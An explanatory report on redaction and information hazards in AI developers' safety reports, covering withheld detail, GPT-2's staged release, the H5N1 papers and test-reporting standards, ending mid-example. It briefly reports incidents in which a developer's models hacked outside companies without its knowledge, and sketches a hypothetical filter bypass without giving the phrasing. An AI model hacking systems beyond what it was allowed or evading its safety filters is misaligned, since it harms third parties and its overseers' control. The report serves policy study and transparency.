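# Redaction, withheld detail and information hazards in AI developers' public safety reports

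## What developers publish, what they hold back, and why

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish safety reports that describe a model's risks and the safeguards around it, but they leave out some of what they know. Some of the withheld material could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system, and some would mainly help a competitor. Governments, researchers and customers use the reports to judge whether a company is handling a dangerous technology carefully enough, so it matters to them what is missing and whether the developer had a good reason for leaving it out.

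### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when they appear. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared several of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share much the same structure. The developer sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which it must strengthen its safeguards, and tests its models against them. It also protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, limits what users can get the model to do, and names conditions under which it would halt development or release.

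The wording of a threshold can determine whether a model crosses it. In its July 2026 industry scorecard, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the advocacy group Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons between February and August 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes. The old threshold covered AI that can "significantly help" attackers, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic judged that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift (more ability than they would have without the model) but still fall short of the new threshold.

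A system card is the safety report that a developer issues with a particular model. It usually includes dangerous-capability tests, which check whether the model can help with serious harm such as a biological or cyber attack. In a risk report, which comes out periodically, a developer argues how large the risk from its models is. Anthropic plans to publish one every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered all of the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and assessed safeguards as well as capabilities. Its verdicts included "very low" for the danger that AI-automated research gets out of control and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) avoided the more usual term "safety case" because they were describing the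 risk as they saw it and did not want to imply that the company had reached some level fixed in advance.

### Five ways of holding back

Redaction means removing a passage while showing that something was removed. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 report lists "[Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on levels of protection and another on the security of model weights. The company also removed the appendix's title, so readers know that it exists but not what it covers. Some reports include a redaction statement, which explains what kind of information the developer removed, why, and whether the conclusions depend on it. Anthropic (2025) opened its pilot report with a partial statement that gave its reasons for the cuts and named the people who had seen the uncut text.

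Outsiders seldom notice omissions because nothing shows that text is missing. One possible case became known only because an outside reviewer had read two versions of the same document. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." This was an omission, rather than a redaction, if the public text did not mark the cut. In that case, the public version made Anthropic seem more certain than it was.

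Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a developer withheld something or overlooked it. Anthropic's February report did not mention the platforms where contractors chat with its models to produce training feedback. The filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for roughly 50,000 people on those platforms since May 2025. Anthropic later wrote that it "did not consider" the platforms when assessing risk, and it raised its estimate of the February risk from very low to low. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the August report as mildly good news, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it."

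A developer can also publish a summary in place of data. In August 2026, members of the US Congress wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked outside companies without its knowledge. They acknowledged that Anthropic had disclosed some information but complained that it had not released the logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Evaluators do this too, on a smaller scale. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity about work at METR, noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that METR's investigation of an incident at the AI platform Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code.

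The evidence in safety reports can be weeks or months old by the time the public sees it. Anthropic's August 2026 report, published on August 14, covered events up to July 15. The pilot report took longer. It covered evidence up to August 20, 2025, and Anthropic published it on October 28, after several rounds of revision with an internal review team and METR that made the report more trustworthy but delayed it. By then Anthropic had newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the report's conclusions did not cover.

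Finally, a developer can release material only to selected readers. METR read a private version of the August 2026 report, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Giving different audiences different amounts of detail is called tiered disclosure, and it overlaps with the other methods. For example, METR may see a passage in full while the public sees it blacked out or summarized in one line.

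### The reasons developers give

Developers and the people who study them give seven main reasons for holding material back:

- Help to attackers. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to grow a pathogen is itself a set of instructions. In April 2026 Anthropic cut text from its report on a model called Mythos Preview on the ground that it "would increase misuse-related risk".
- Exposure of safeguards. In November 2019 OpenAI released a detector that recognised text from its GPT-2 model about 95% of the time. It conceded that adversaries who had the detector could evade it more easily, and published it anyway to help researchers.
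- Security of the company. A think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends in IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers report signs of insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence.
- Trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training methods as examples of commercially sensitive information.
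- Speeding up rivals. Anthropic used this ground for its cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).
- Spoiling tests. Models learn from huge collections of text, and a published test can end up among them. A high score then shows memory and says little about ability. Some of Anthropic's tests leaked into its training data despite a mechanism for keeping them out, according to The Next Web.
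- Legal secrecy. A contract or a law can forbid publication whatever the author would prefer. METR reviewed the August report on terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information from METR's own text.

Unlike the other worries, the worry about rivals can have both a commercial and a safety motive. If faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, a technique that speeds up any laboratory raises the risk for everyone, and keeping it secret is a precaution. The same technique is also worth a great deal of money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, so the safety motive may well be sincere, but a reader cannot tell from a redacted paragraph how much each motive influenced the redaction.

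A developer worried about safety would want to publish information that makes a rival's models safer without making them more capable, while one worried about market share would not. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies already study each other's system cards and risk reports for help with practical problems such as monitoring, but that the documents usually contain too little detail to be as useful as they could be. Anthropic has published some information of this kind, including the failure on its contractor platforms, which it disclosed partly so that other developers would look for the same gap. A company's record of publishing such information is fair but imperfect evidence of its motives, since many methods improve both safety and capability.

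### Two interests in conflict

Outsiders need evidence to check a safety claim, but some of that evidence does harm if it spreads. Theorists call a risk that comes from spreading true information an information hazard. Anthropic wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions but says it cannot publish everything that bears on them. Its answer is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish their reasoning and as much of the evidence as they can.

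How well this works depends on what the evaluators can publish. If METR reads everything but publishes only a verdict, the public has to trust METR instead of the company. Cotra, despite the connection to METR, thinks that is too little. In Cotra's view, outsiders will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but they should be able to read the evidence and disagree with the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Scientists outside the industry also have less to gain from speed than company staff do, and published evidence lets them tell whether an evaluator is demanding or friendly.

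Cotra accepts that redactions to protect intellectual property, and limits on staff time, will always keep evaluators somewhat short of this. Developers can also publish part of the information about an incident. In August 2026 Anthropic had a copy of its model Claude read internal messages, documents and code and then review the draft risk report. The review criticized the company for fully redacting one of the incidents most relevant to whether its models share human aims, instead of publishing an abstracted version. A company's own model is hardly an independent critic, but Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. It still published the report with the incident blacked out.

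### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI faced an early form of this problem over whether to release a whole model. On February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, it announced GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It declined to release the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", but published a technical paper and a much smaller version.

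Critics objected to how OpenAI handled its decision to withhold the model as much as to the decision itself. VentureBeat pointed out that other researchers could not fully verify or replicate the results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but argued that hinting at dangers without providing evidence carried its own risks. The same objection applies to a risk report that names a danger and redacts the evidence for it.

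OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version of 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between stages it looked for harm. In August it said it had given the unreleased full model to four research organisations, and it published a legal agreement that others could use for similar sharing. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and the small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest. More worryingly, a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that, with further training, GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

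In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and added that it could not be aware of every threat. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. The outcome fits both explanations equally well, and we can't observe what would have happened without the delay. The episode does show that secrecy could gain only a little time. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI finished its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process but doubted that it deserved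 "all the fanfare".

A staged release also depends on the withheld part staying withheld. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

By 2026 Anthropic was dividing access by user instead of by date. Its public *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards.

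## Deciding whether a detail is dangerous to publish

Anthropic can offer one model with different safeguards to different users because it controls the accounts. An author can't control who reads a published sentence, and so has to judge beforehand who will read it and what they could do with it. Much of the theory behind that judgement comes from outside the AI companies. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the ways true information can do harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to biology, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders.

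Bostrom, a philosopher, uses "information hazard" for anything from a leaked bomb blueprint to a film ending that a review gives away. He thinks that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of the information are so much larger. The exceptions are hard to identify, but a developer can find them by working through some questions in order.

### Who could use it, and what it would add

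The first consideration is who could act on the detail. Lewis and colleagues point out that only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight mostly helps people who are nearly experts, working code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train one. Similarly, in a safety report, a model's score on a biology test is of little practical use to a novice, but a transcript of its correct answers might be.

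The next consideration is how much the detail adds to what is already public. Lewis and colleagues reserve the high-risk label for information that gives a "significant capacity to cause harm over what is already widely available". This depends on who the attackers are as well as on what has been published. A few sophisticated attackers will probably rediscover anything that is easy to discover, so withholding it gains little. If the worry is a large number of unskilled attackers, withholding even an easy discovery can help, because many of them would never make it alone.

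Repeating a detail that is already public can also do harm. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. An attacker must search many options for ones that work, so a warning from experts about one of them shortens the search. Lewis and colleagues give the example of al-Qaeda, which began a bioterror programme after noticing how much bioterrorism worried the United States. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes a more recent case, in which scientists published methods for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and press coverage then spelled out the implications.

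Hiding information also draws attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A redaction in a safety report probably has a weak version of the same effect, since readers can see from it roughly where the company thinks the danger lies.

### What defenders gain, and whether anyone can fix the harm

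The same detail may help the people who protect the public. Shevlane and Dafoe ask similar questions about them: would they have known anyway, can they use the knowledge, and how many more of them will work on a solution once it is published? In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could modify smallpox in the same way. Some experts thought the paper should never have been published. Others thought it was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs. Some knowledge has almost no defensive use, such as a centrifuge blueprint, which Shevlane and Dafoe note does not help anyone build a better bunker.

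Shevlane and Dafoe treat software flaws and biological findings differently mainly because defenders who understand a threat still need a remedy. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, which removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Publishing a flaw, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch, therefore does little harm and helps defenders a lot. Some pathogens have no equivalent of a patch. HIV still had no vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, and instructions for making a similarly stubborn virus would give attackers a weapon and do very little to help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that the balance may again favour publication where doctors could develop a treatment within a reasonable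 time.

Knowing the field therefore gives only a rough idea of how quickly a fix can reach the people who need it. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. A remedy existed, but it meant giving up master keys or changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, although publishing such a finding was normal in computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe use the case to warn AI researchers against adopting computer security's habits without checking that the same conditions hold.

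Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that the conditions often do not hold for AI, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases. Their argument is a good reason to stop assuming that openness is safe, but it is weaker support for assuming that openness is dangerous, because they reasoned from the properties of the technology and did not count incidents.

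A safety report can describe a weakness in a filter, which resembles a software flaw, and include the answer that got past the filter, which resembles a biological finding. Sometimes both appear on the same page.

Shevlane and Dafoe also acknowledge that they leave out every benefit of publication other than security. One benefit they mention in passing is that openness lets outsiders hold laboratories to account. That may be a side effect of publishing an ordinary research paper, but it's the main reason to publish a safety report. A detail that rates as slightly harmful on their scale might still be worth publishing if the report's main conclusion depends on it.

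### Pieces that combine, and second thoughts

Pieces of information that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Lewis and colleagues compare this to a puzzle in which a piece is less hazardous the more of the others remain unknown, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. That piece may be a broadly useful technique or a practical skill that biologists learn at the bench and seldom write down, rather than an experimental result.

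An author therefore can't judge from a sentence alone whether it is safe to publish. Suppose one system card mentions that a model handled every stage of a laboratory task except one, and the next card, a few months later, reports that the new model has no remaining gaps. Neither sentence explains how to do the task, but an attacker who reads both learns which model to use and what for. The person checking the second card needs to compare it with the first, and with whatever other companies and outside testers have published on the same task.

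The last question is whether the author could take the detail back once it is published, which is almost never possible. An author who withholds something can usually publish it later, so there is an argument for waiting in doubtful cases. Lewis and colleagues say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. They add that hazards change. A genome sequence becomes more dangerous as the equipment for building organisms from scratch gets cheaper, so an author should consider the next few years as well as the present.

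However, waiting to publish leaves defenders without the information, and a late, visible attempt at secrecy draws attention to what it is meant to hide.

### The H5N1 papers

Two influenza papers raised most of these questions in practice in 2011 and 2012. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had found that H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread through the air between mammals. The virus rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" before publication, and the media covered the story eagerly.

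The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. The board had no legal authority over publication, as Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that all 23 members voted for redaction. On December 20, 2011, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, passed on the advice in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The advice, which was not binding, was for the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out "the methodological and other details that could enable replication". NIH added that the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

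The plan depended on that system, and nobody had built it. *Science* said it would need a "written, transparent plan" for sharing the missing parts with responsible scientists who asked. In January the influenza researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka (CIDRAP News, *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, 2012). They discussed redaction with restricted sharing and decided that it was "not viable" for these papers. According to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), they thought such a system would be hard to create and regulate quickly because national and international laws were so complex.

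Since 1985, US policy had allowed only open publication or classification, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, and the government could hardly classify work that scientists had done in unclassified laboratories.

When the board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, it read revised manuscripts, questioned both authors and heard a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further revision. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters called Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling"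 and doubted that surveillance systems were good enough to use them soon. In April the director of NIH and the US health secretary accepted the majority's advice, The Scientist reported. The two journals published the studies in full in May and June, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

It isn't clear how far the board changed its mind about the danger and how far it ran out of options. New information mattered, since the authors' clarifications made the work look less dangerous than it had in the autumn. But one member, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work" because no agency would take on passing the details to those who needed them. Another, Michael Osterholm, accused NIH of "kicking the can down the road" on the harder policy questions, which NIH disputed in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for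 NSABB*. The vote count doesn't resolve this, because without a way to share the full text privately, a member who still preferred redaction had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the details even from public-health laboratories.

In November the board set out four conditions for restricting such research in NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012): the result should pose a risk of substantial harm, the harm should be possible soon, countermeasures should be missing or inadequate, and misuse should need little extra information or skill. The board did not require all four, since one very severe risk could be decisive. It conceded that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments", and that no system yet existed for showing findings only to those who needed them. That gap remained when a later proposal,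 *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, recommended platforms that give different researchers different levels of access.

An AI developer that redacts a passage for safety reasons without first arranging who else may read it is in the same position as the board was in December 2011.

### One weakness, before and after the fix

Whether a detail is dangerous to publish can change even if the detail itself doesn't. In a hypothetical case, testers find that a certain way of phrasing requests gets past the filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The model runs on the developer's own computers, and the developer is about to publish its system card.

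Before the developer fixes the filter, nearly every consideration favours withholding the trick. Anyone with an account could use it, though only people with some laboratory skill could do much harm with the answers. If only the testers know the trick, publishing it would add a great deal to what is public, and publication cannot be undone. Only the developer can repair the filter, and a private message gives it everything it needs, so publication would do little for defenders beyond pressing the developer to hurry and warning other companies.

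The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* similarly recommends sharing details of a specific weakness only with those who have to act on them, such as the developer, the evaluator and national security agencies. The details can be shared more widely once the developer has patched the weakness, or after a preset time such as 12 months.

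The Forum would let trusted experts know that some model has a weakness, provided that the message does not reveal which model or what method. A system card is about one named model, so it can't meet that condition. A developer that follows the guidelines strictly will publish a card that gives no sign of a weakness it knows about, and outsiders will assume that none was found. The least bad option is probably to state lower confidence in the filter without explaining why. If the developer can't do even that, it has a strong reason to delay the card or the model.

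After the fix, the trick no longer works on this model, and publishing it starts to help people. Other developers can check their own filters, researchers can judge how well the repair works, and the public can learn how long the weakness lasted. Anthropic gave the first reason when it disclosed that filters had been off on its contractor platforms. Before publishing, the developer should still check whether the repair stops the whole family of similar requests or only the wording that the testers reported. It should also check whether rival models share the weakness. If they do, their makers need a warning and some time, much as software vendors do before a flaw becomes public.

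A repair doesn't make every detail less dangerous. If the developer has released the model's weights for download, it can't repair the copies that people already hold, so the trick still works on them. The answers about biology that testers obtained through the hole also remain as dangerous as before, so the developer may publish how the testers got through the filter but withhold the answers.

The 12-month limit is also risky. It stops a company from withholding details forever by calling a weakness unfixed, but it also releases a working method when the weakness can't be fixed. A fixed date makes sense when the worst outcome is embarrassment or modest harm. For the most serious biological risks, it would be safer to set a date by which someone must review the decision than a date on which the details come out automatically.

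### Can anyone make these judgements well?

Some evidence supports the objection that experts overrate hazards. Holtcamp cites a review of 734 research registrations at NIH in which screeners first flagged 1.6%, about a dozen, as possibly of serious concern. On closer inspection they found none whose results someone could readily use to harm the public. Lewis and colleagues describe an overestimate that did damage. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins appeared not to neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no treatment. That also limited the number of laboratories that could work on one. When other laboratories obtained the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

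These cases show that alarm is often wrong and that secrecy slows its correction. They tell us less about rare severe cases, because a screening of several hundred ordinary projects probably wouldn't include one. But the advice to be cautious when uncertain is easy to abuse, because a developer can nearly always find some uncertainty. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Lewis and colleagues say that information clarifying the size of a hazard is very valuable, which should count against a developer that cites uncertainty and then withholds the evidence that would reduce it.

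A different worry is that each author decides alone. Suppose that ten laboratories hold the same dangerous detail, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Academic incentives make it worse because, as Lewis and colleagues observe, universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers withheld. Companies tend to withhold details, because a developer takes the blame if someone misuses a detail from its report, while the benefits of a better-informed public go mostly to other people.

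Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that authors ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This rules out the common excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway, because if everyone argued that way, nobody would hold anything back. Two master's students at Brown University reasoned much like this about GPT-2, and released their own copy to show how easily a malicious actor could make one. The rule works less well when others ignore it, since a developer that withholds what its rivals publish gives up the benefits of openness without preventing any harm. It also helps against excessive redaction, since few companies would want every safety report to be blank. Each can ask whether its own redactions would be tolerable if every developer made them.

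The newest objection is that AI models may be able to reconstruct what a developer removed. Capable models affect both ends of the Goldilocks zone. They make publication more dangerous by helping less skilled people apply what is published, and they make redaction less useful by helping more skilled people work out what is missing. The evidence for the second effect is indirect. Anthropic's judgement that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift implies that the models can supply some knowledge those people lack, but not that a model could restore a particular blacked-out paragraph.

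Whether a model could reconstruct a redacted paragraph probably depends on what the paragraph contained. A model may well be able to work out a missing step that follows from published science, but it can only guess at the result of a private experiment, or at which of many possible phrasings defeats a filter. An attacker then has to test the guesses. In biology that takes a laboratory and weeks of work, so a redaction can still leave an attacker with a lot to do even if the model's list of guesses includes the right answer. An attacker can test guesses against a live filter in minutes, so a redaction there causes much less delay. In both cases the surrounding text narrows the guesses, and a model can compare fragments from every report a company has issued far faster than a person could.

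A developer could test its redactions before relying on them by giving the redacted draft to its strongest model, with the safeguards off, and to the best downloadable model. Each model would try to fill the gaps, and experts would compare the results with the original. If the downloadable model succeeds, the redaction keeps evidence from honest readers but barely slows an attacker, so the developer should either restore the passage or cut the surrounding text that revealed it. If only the developer's model succeeds, the redaction still has some value, roughly until downloadable models catch up.

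## Reporting dangerous-capability tests without giving instructions

Dangerous-capability tests are awkward to write up because the questions concern steps towards a weapon, and a model's correct answers can amount to instructions. But most of a test report is other information, such as the number of questions and the score that human experts reached. A developer that treats the whole test as sensitive withholds a lot of information that no attacker could use.

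### The parts of a test report

One example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), designed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all reported scores on some version of it. The model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, which takes practical knowledge that beginners usually lack.

A report on such a test should begin by describing what sort of attacker the developer has in mind, what the attacker wants to make, and which missing skill the model might supply. Without this description, readers can't tell whether the test is relevant. For example, a model that excels at troubleshooting is little help to an attacker whose main obstacle is buying materials. Describing the attacker as "a biology graduate with a small budget" adds almost no risk, but describing the most promising route to a weapon would create an attention hazard.

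Developers can safely publish the type of task they used, and leaving it vague can badly mislead readers. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on VCT, a virology test, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one right answer. In a harder format that SecureBio later recommended, where the model must pick every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached their ceiling. OpenAI had named the format, but a reader who didn't know why it mattered would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology.

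A sample question is riskier to publish than a score, because its answer may be hazardous and publishing it can spoil the test. But a score means little to readers who don't know what the questions are like. In 2025 Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan and reason. One question with the pathogen's name removed would have shown them, and publishing it would hardly have spoiled the other 32.

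Developers can publish the number of questions and the uncertainty of the score at no extra cost, and readers need both to tell a real difference from luck. The human baseline, the score that people reach on the same test, costs money to collect but reveals no method. At most it draws attention to a model that beats experts. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers learned that it had improved but not how it compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is rough because the experts had taken the harder format of VCT.

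Testers also have to report how hard they tried to draw out the model's full ability, a process evaluators call elicitation, because a low score after little effort does not show that the model lacks the ability. But the prompts and tools that raise a score would also be useful to an attacker, and they may be worth money to a rival. Testers can give readers a fair idea of their effort without revealing the method by reporting the number of hours they spent and the kinds of tools they used.

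The remaining items are the score, the threshold and the conclusion. Published scores show attackers which model is most capable, although they could learn much the same by trying several. Without the scores, readers have to take the developer's word for the result. Developers nearly always publish the conclusion, but it is only as credible as the evidence that comes with it. Whether to publish thresholds is a harder question, and developers have several arguments for hiding them.

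### The Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sets out who should see which parts of a biological test. The Forum's member companies wrote these rules for themselves, since they also publish the reports.

The public tier includes the research question, the broad scientific field, the general method, the background of any human participants, the models tested, how testers calculated the results, the main findings and the study's limitations. It also includes an example question with any hazardous words removed. If a test is already public, the Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting the methods and results in full.

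The middle tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers, key vendors and other AI developers. They would see the full threat description, the detailed methods and interpretation of results, and the tools or extra training that testers used to strengthen the model. Only people who need the information to make decisions would see the private tier, which covers specific weaknesses in a model, the training data that made a model better at a biological test, and private question sets.

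Eight of the 18 items carry an asterisk, which means that their tier can change depending on the results. For example, testers should normally name the model, but not if the results would point attackers to an especially vulnerable model that is not yet public. If the model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Some of the experts it consulted argued that developers should publish more than usual when they make an "inability claim", a claim that the model can't do something dangerous.

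There is a good argument for publishing more detail when a model fails a dangerous-capability test than when it succeeds. A report of a failed test contains little that could help an attacker. Outsiders also have more reason to check it, because the claim usually lets the developer avoid stronger safeguards, while a company that announces that its own model is dangerous is easier to believe. One side effect is that anyone who knows the developer follows this rule can guess from a thin report that the model succeeded.

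To judge a claim that a low score rules out a dangerous capability, a reader needs to know how hard the testers tried and how they interpreted the result, but the Forum puts the details of both in its middle tier. The Forum acknowledges in a footnote that many experts wanted elicitation methods to be public, but that there was not enough agreement. It suggests publishing the hours spent or the general type of tool instead.

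### How STREAM handles hazardous detail

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's results, baselines and interpretation. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting the minimum, and nothing otherwise. The standard applies to scored sets of questions or tasks, not to trials with human volunteers. It rates only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test if its report made the flaws plain.

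Developers can leave out hazardous details without losing points if they state in the report that they gave those particular details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party supplies a statement about them. For example, a developer might withhold the techniques it used to get past a model's safeguards, and an institute that had read them would confirm that the attempt was thorough. The public still has to trust the institute, but it knows that details were left out and that someone outside the company has seen them.

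McCaslin and colleagues prefer redaction for sample questions. In their invented example, a question about enhancing a pathogen, they black out the pathogen, the trait and the gene, and replace the steps of the answer with a note that four steps, of about 600 words, are missing. The reader can still see that the model had to write a detailed laboratory procedure, and that the question is of average difficulty for the test. Elsewhere in their sample text, an imaginary developer has tested 12 threat scenarios that it can't describe in detail because of information hazards. It publishes only the conclusion, and adds that six government biosecurity experts confirmed its risk rating based on the test results and this internal testing.

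STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, calls for more public detail than the Forum does, including a list of elicitation methods and an account of how each result affected the conclusion. The gap is smaller in practice, because the Forum allows general versions of these in public and STREAM allows omissions with an outside statement. The main disagreement is over whether publishing or withholding needs to be justified. Under the Forum's tiers, elicitation methods stay within trusted networks unless there is good reason to publish them, while STREAM requires the developer to publish them or get an outside party to vouch for what it left out.

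Reed and colleagues, who all helped write the standard, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed available. For 16 of the 23 criteria they compared, at least one report partly met the criterion. No report met the other seven. None of the reports printed a sample question, described elicitation in full, or stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Safety might explain the missing questions and elicitation details, but it can't explain the missing statement about evidence, because a sentence like "We would have raised the risk level if the model had beaten experts on two tests" wouldn't help someone grow a virus.

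McCaslin and colleagues planned to revise the standard, but version 1 still appears to be current. In April 2026 IAPS recommended that developers use the standard in risk reports about their internal models, so that readers can compare companies.

### One result at three levels of detail

Suppose that a developer has tested an unreleased model on laboratory troubleshooting and wants to report that it can't yet help a beginner. All the details here are invented. The shortest version might read:

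> We tested whether the model could help a novice with laboratory work. It scored below our threshold, and we consider the risk low.

A version with figures might read:

> We are concerned about a biology graduate with no laboratory experience who tries to grow a known virus. The test has 200 questions on failed experiments, and the model must choose every correct answer from a list. A typical question is: "A culture of [REDACTED] shows [REDACTED] on the third day. Which of these eight changes would help?" Given four hours and internet access, 24 biology graduates averaged 56%. We tested a version of the model that does not refuse requests, gave it web search, and counted its best answer out of five. It scored 41% (95% confidence interval 34% to 48%). Before the test, we told a government institute that we would rule out this danger only if the whole interval was below 50%.

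The complete version would go further:

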